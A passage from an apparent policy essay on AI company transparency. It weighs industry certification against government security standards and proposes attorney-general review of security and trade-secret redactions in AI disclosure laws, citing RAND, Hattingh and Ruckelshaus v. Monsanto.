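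A company could turn to an independent body instead. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), studies seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines options for AI. Under one option, an industry body certifies developers after an outside audit and lists them in a public register, so the public learns which companies passed without the government holding their security plans.

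Mitch and colleagues rate the likely security of this option as medium-low, because participation is voluntary and the industry might set lenient standards to attract members. They rate government-enforced standards highest for security and compliance, but also consider them the heaviest burden on companies. A company that distrusts its government may have good reason to prefer an industry body, but the public would probably get weaker enforcement.

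### When security becomes an excuse

A company can also cite security to hide something embarrassing. At Colossus, local campaigners photographed more gas turbines than xAI had applied for permission to run. If a company could keep its turbine count confidential for security reasons, its neighbors might never learn about a discrepancy like this. Yet the count is of little use to attackers, and they could get it from aerial images anyway.

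Publishing a data center's yearly water use helps residents judge whether it is straining the local supply, and does little to help an intruder get into its cooling controls. The network addresses of those controls are worth protecting, but a company can withhold them and still publish the total. Companies should have to give a reason for each item they withhold, because otherwise a good reason for withholding one can be used to withhold the rest.

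Weak safeguards are a harder case because describing them would help an attacker. The security argument for saying nothing is therefore strongest for the companies with the worst security. An inspector could tell the company about the problem privately, set a deadline for repairs, and then publish whether the company met it. This resembles the usual practice for software flaws. The government-enforced option that Mitch and colleagues outline also includes publicly naming companies that fail to comply.

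Somebody outside the company also has to check the redactions. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) found that draft laws in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois let companies remove whatever they thought necessary to protect trade secrets, with no procedure for contesting the removals. Some drafts let officials request the full text but did not require them to. The Illinois and Michigan drafts required a yearly outside audit, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the expertise or interest to settle disputed claims.

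Existing law already limits what a company can claim as a trade secret. Hattingh explains that information qualifies only if the company keeps it secret, the public does not already know it, and its secrecy makes it commercially valuable. An unpublished training schedule might qualify, but Anthropic's use of New Carlisle could hardly do so, since it is in a public database.

Hattingh proposes that companies should not be able to redact trade secrets that the public needs in order to understand catastrophic risks. A review would work as follows:

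1. The company sends its redactions and the reasons for them to the state's attorney general.
2. The attorney general checks them against the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the company can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The company publishes the corrected version.

American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge claims of trade secrecy, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

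Hattingh's exception would still allow redactions for security. A company that failed to justify redacting a passage as a trade secret could then cite security instead, so the review should cover both kinds of claim. An attorney general's office may not know much about intrusions, but it could ask a national cyber agency whether the company has named a plausible attack and whether the redacted information is already public. New York requires companies to justify redactions and keep the originals, so a reviewer could check the company's reasons against the full text.

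Governments have a legal reason to set the limits of confidentiality early. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, as Hattingh recounts, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish data on Monsanto's pesticides. The Court held that publishing data Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy was an unlawful taking of property, but that publishing data it submitted later without such a promise was not. A government that promised to keep training locations secret forever might therefore face a legal challenge, or have to pay compensation, if it later wanted to publish them. It could avoid this by promising confidentiality only until a set date, such as six months after the training run ends.
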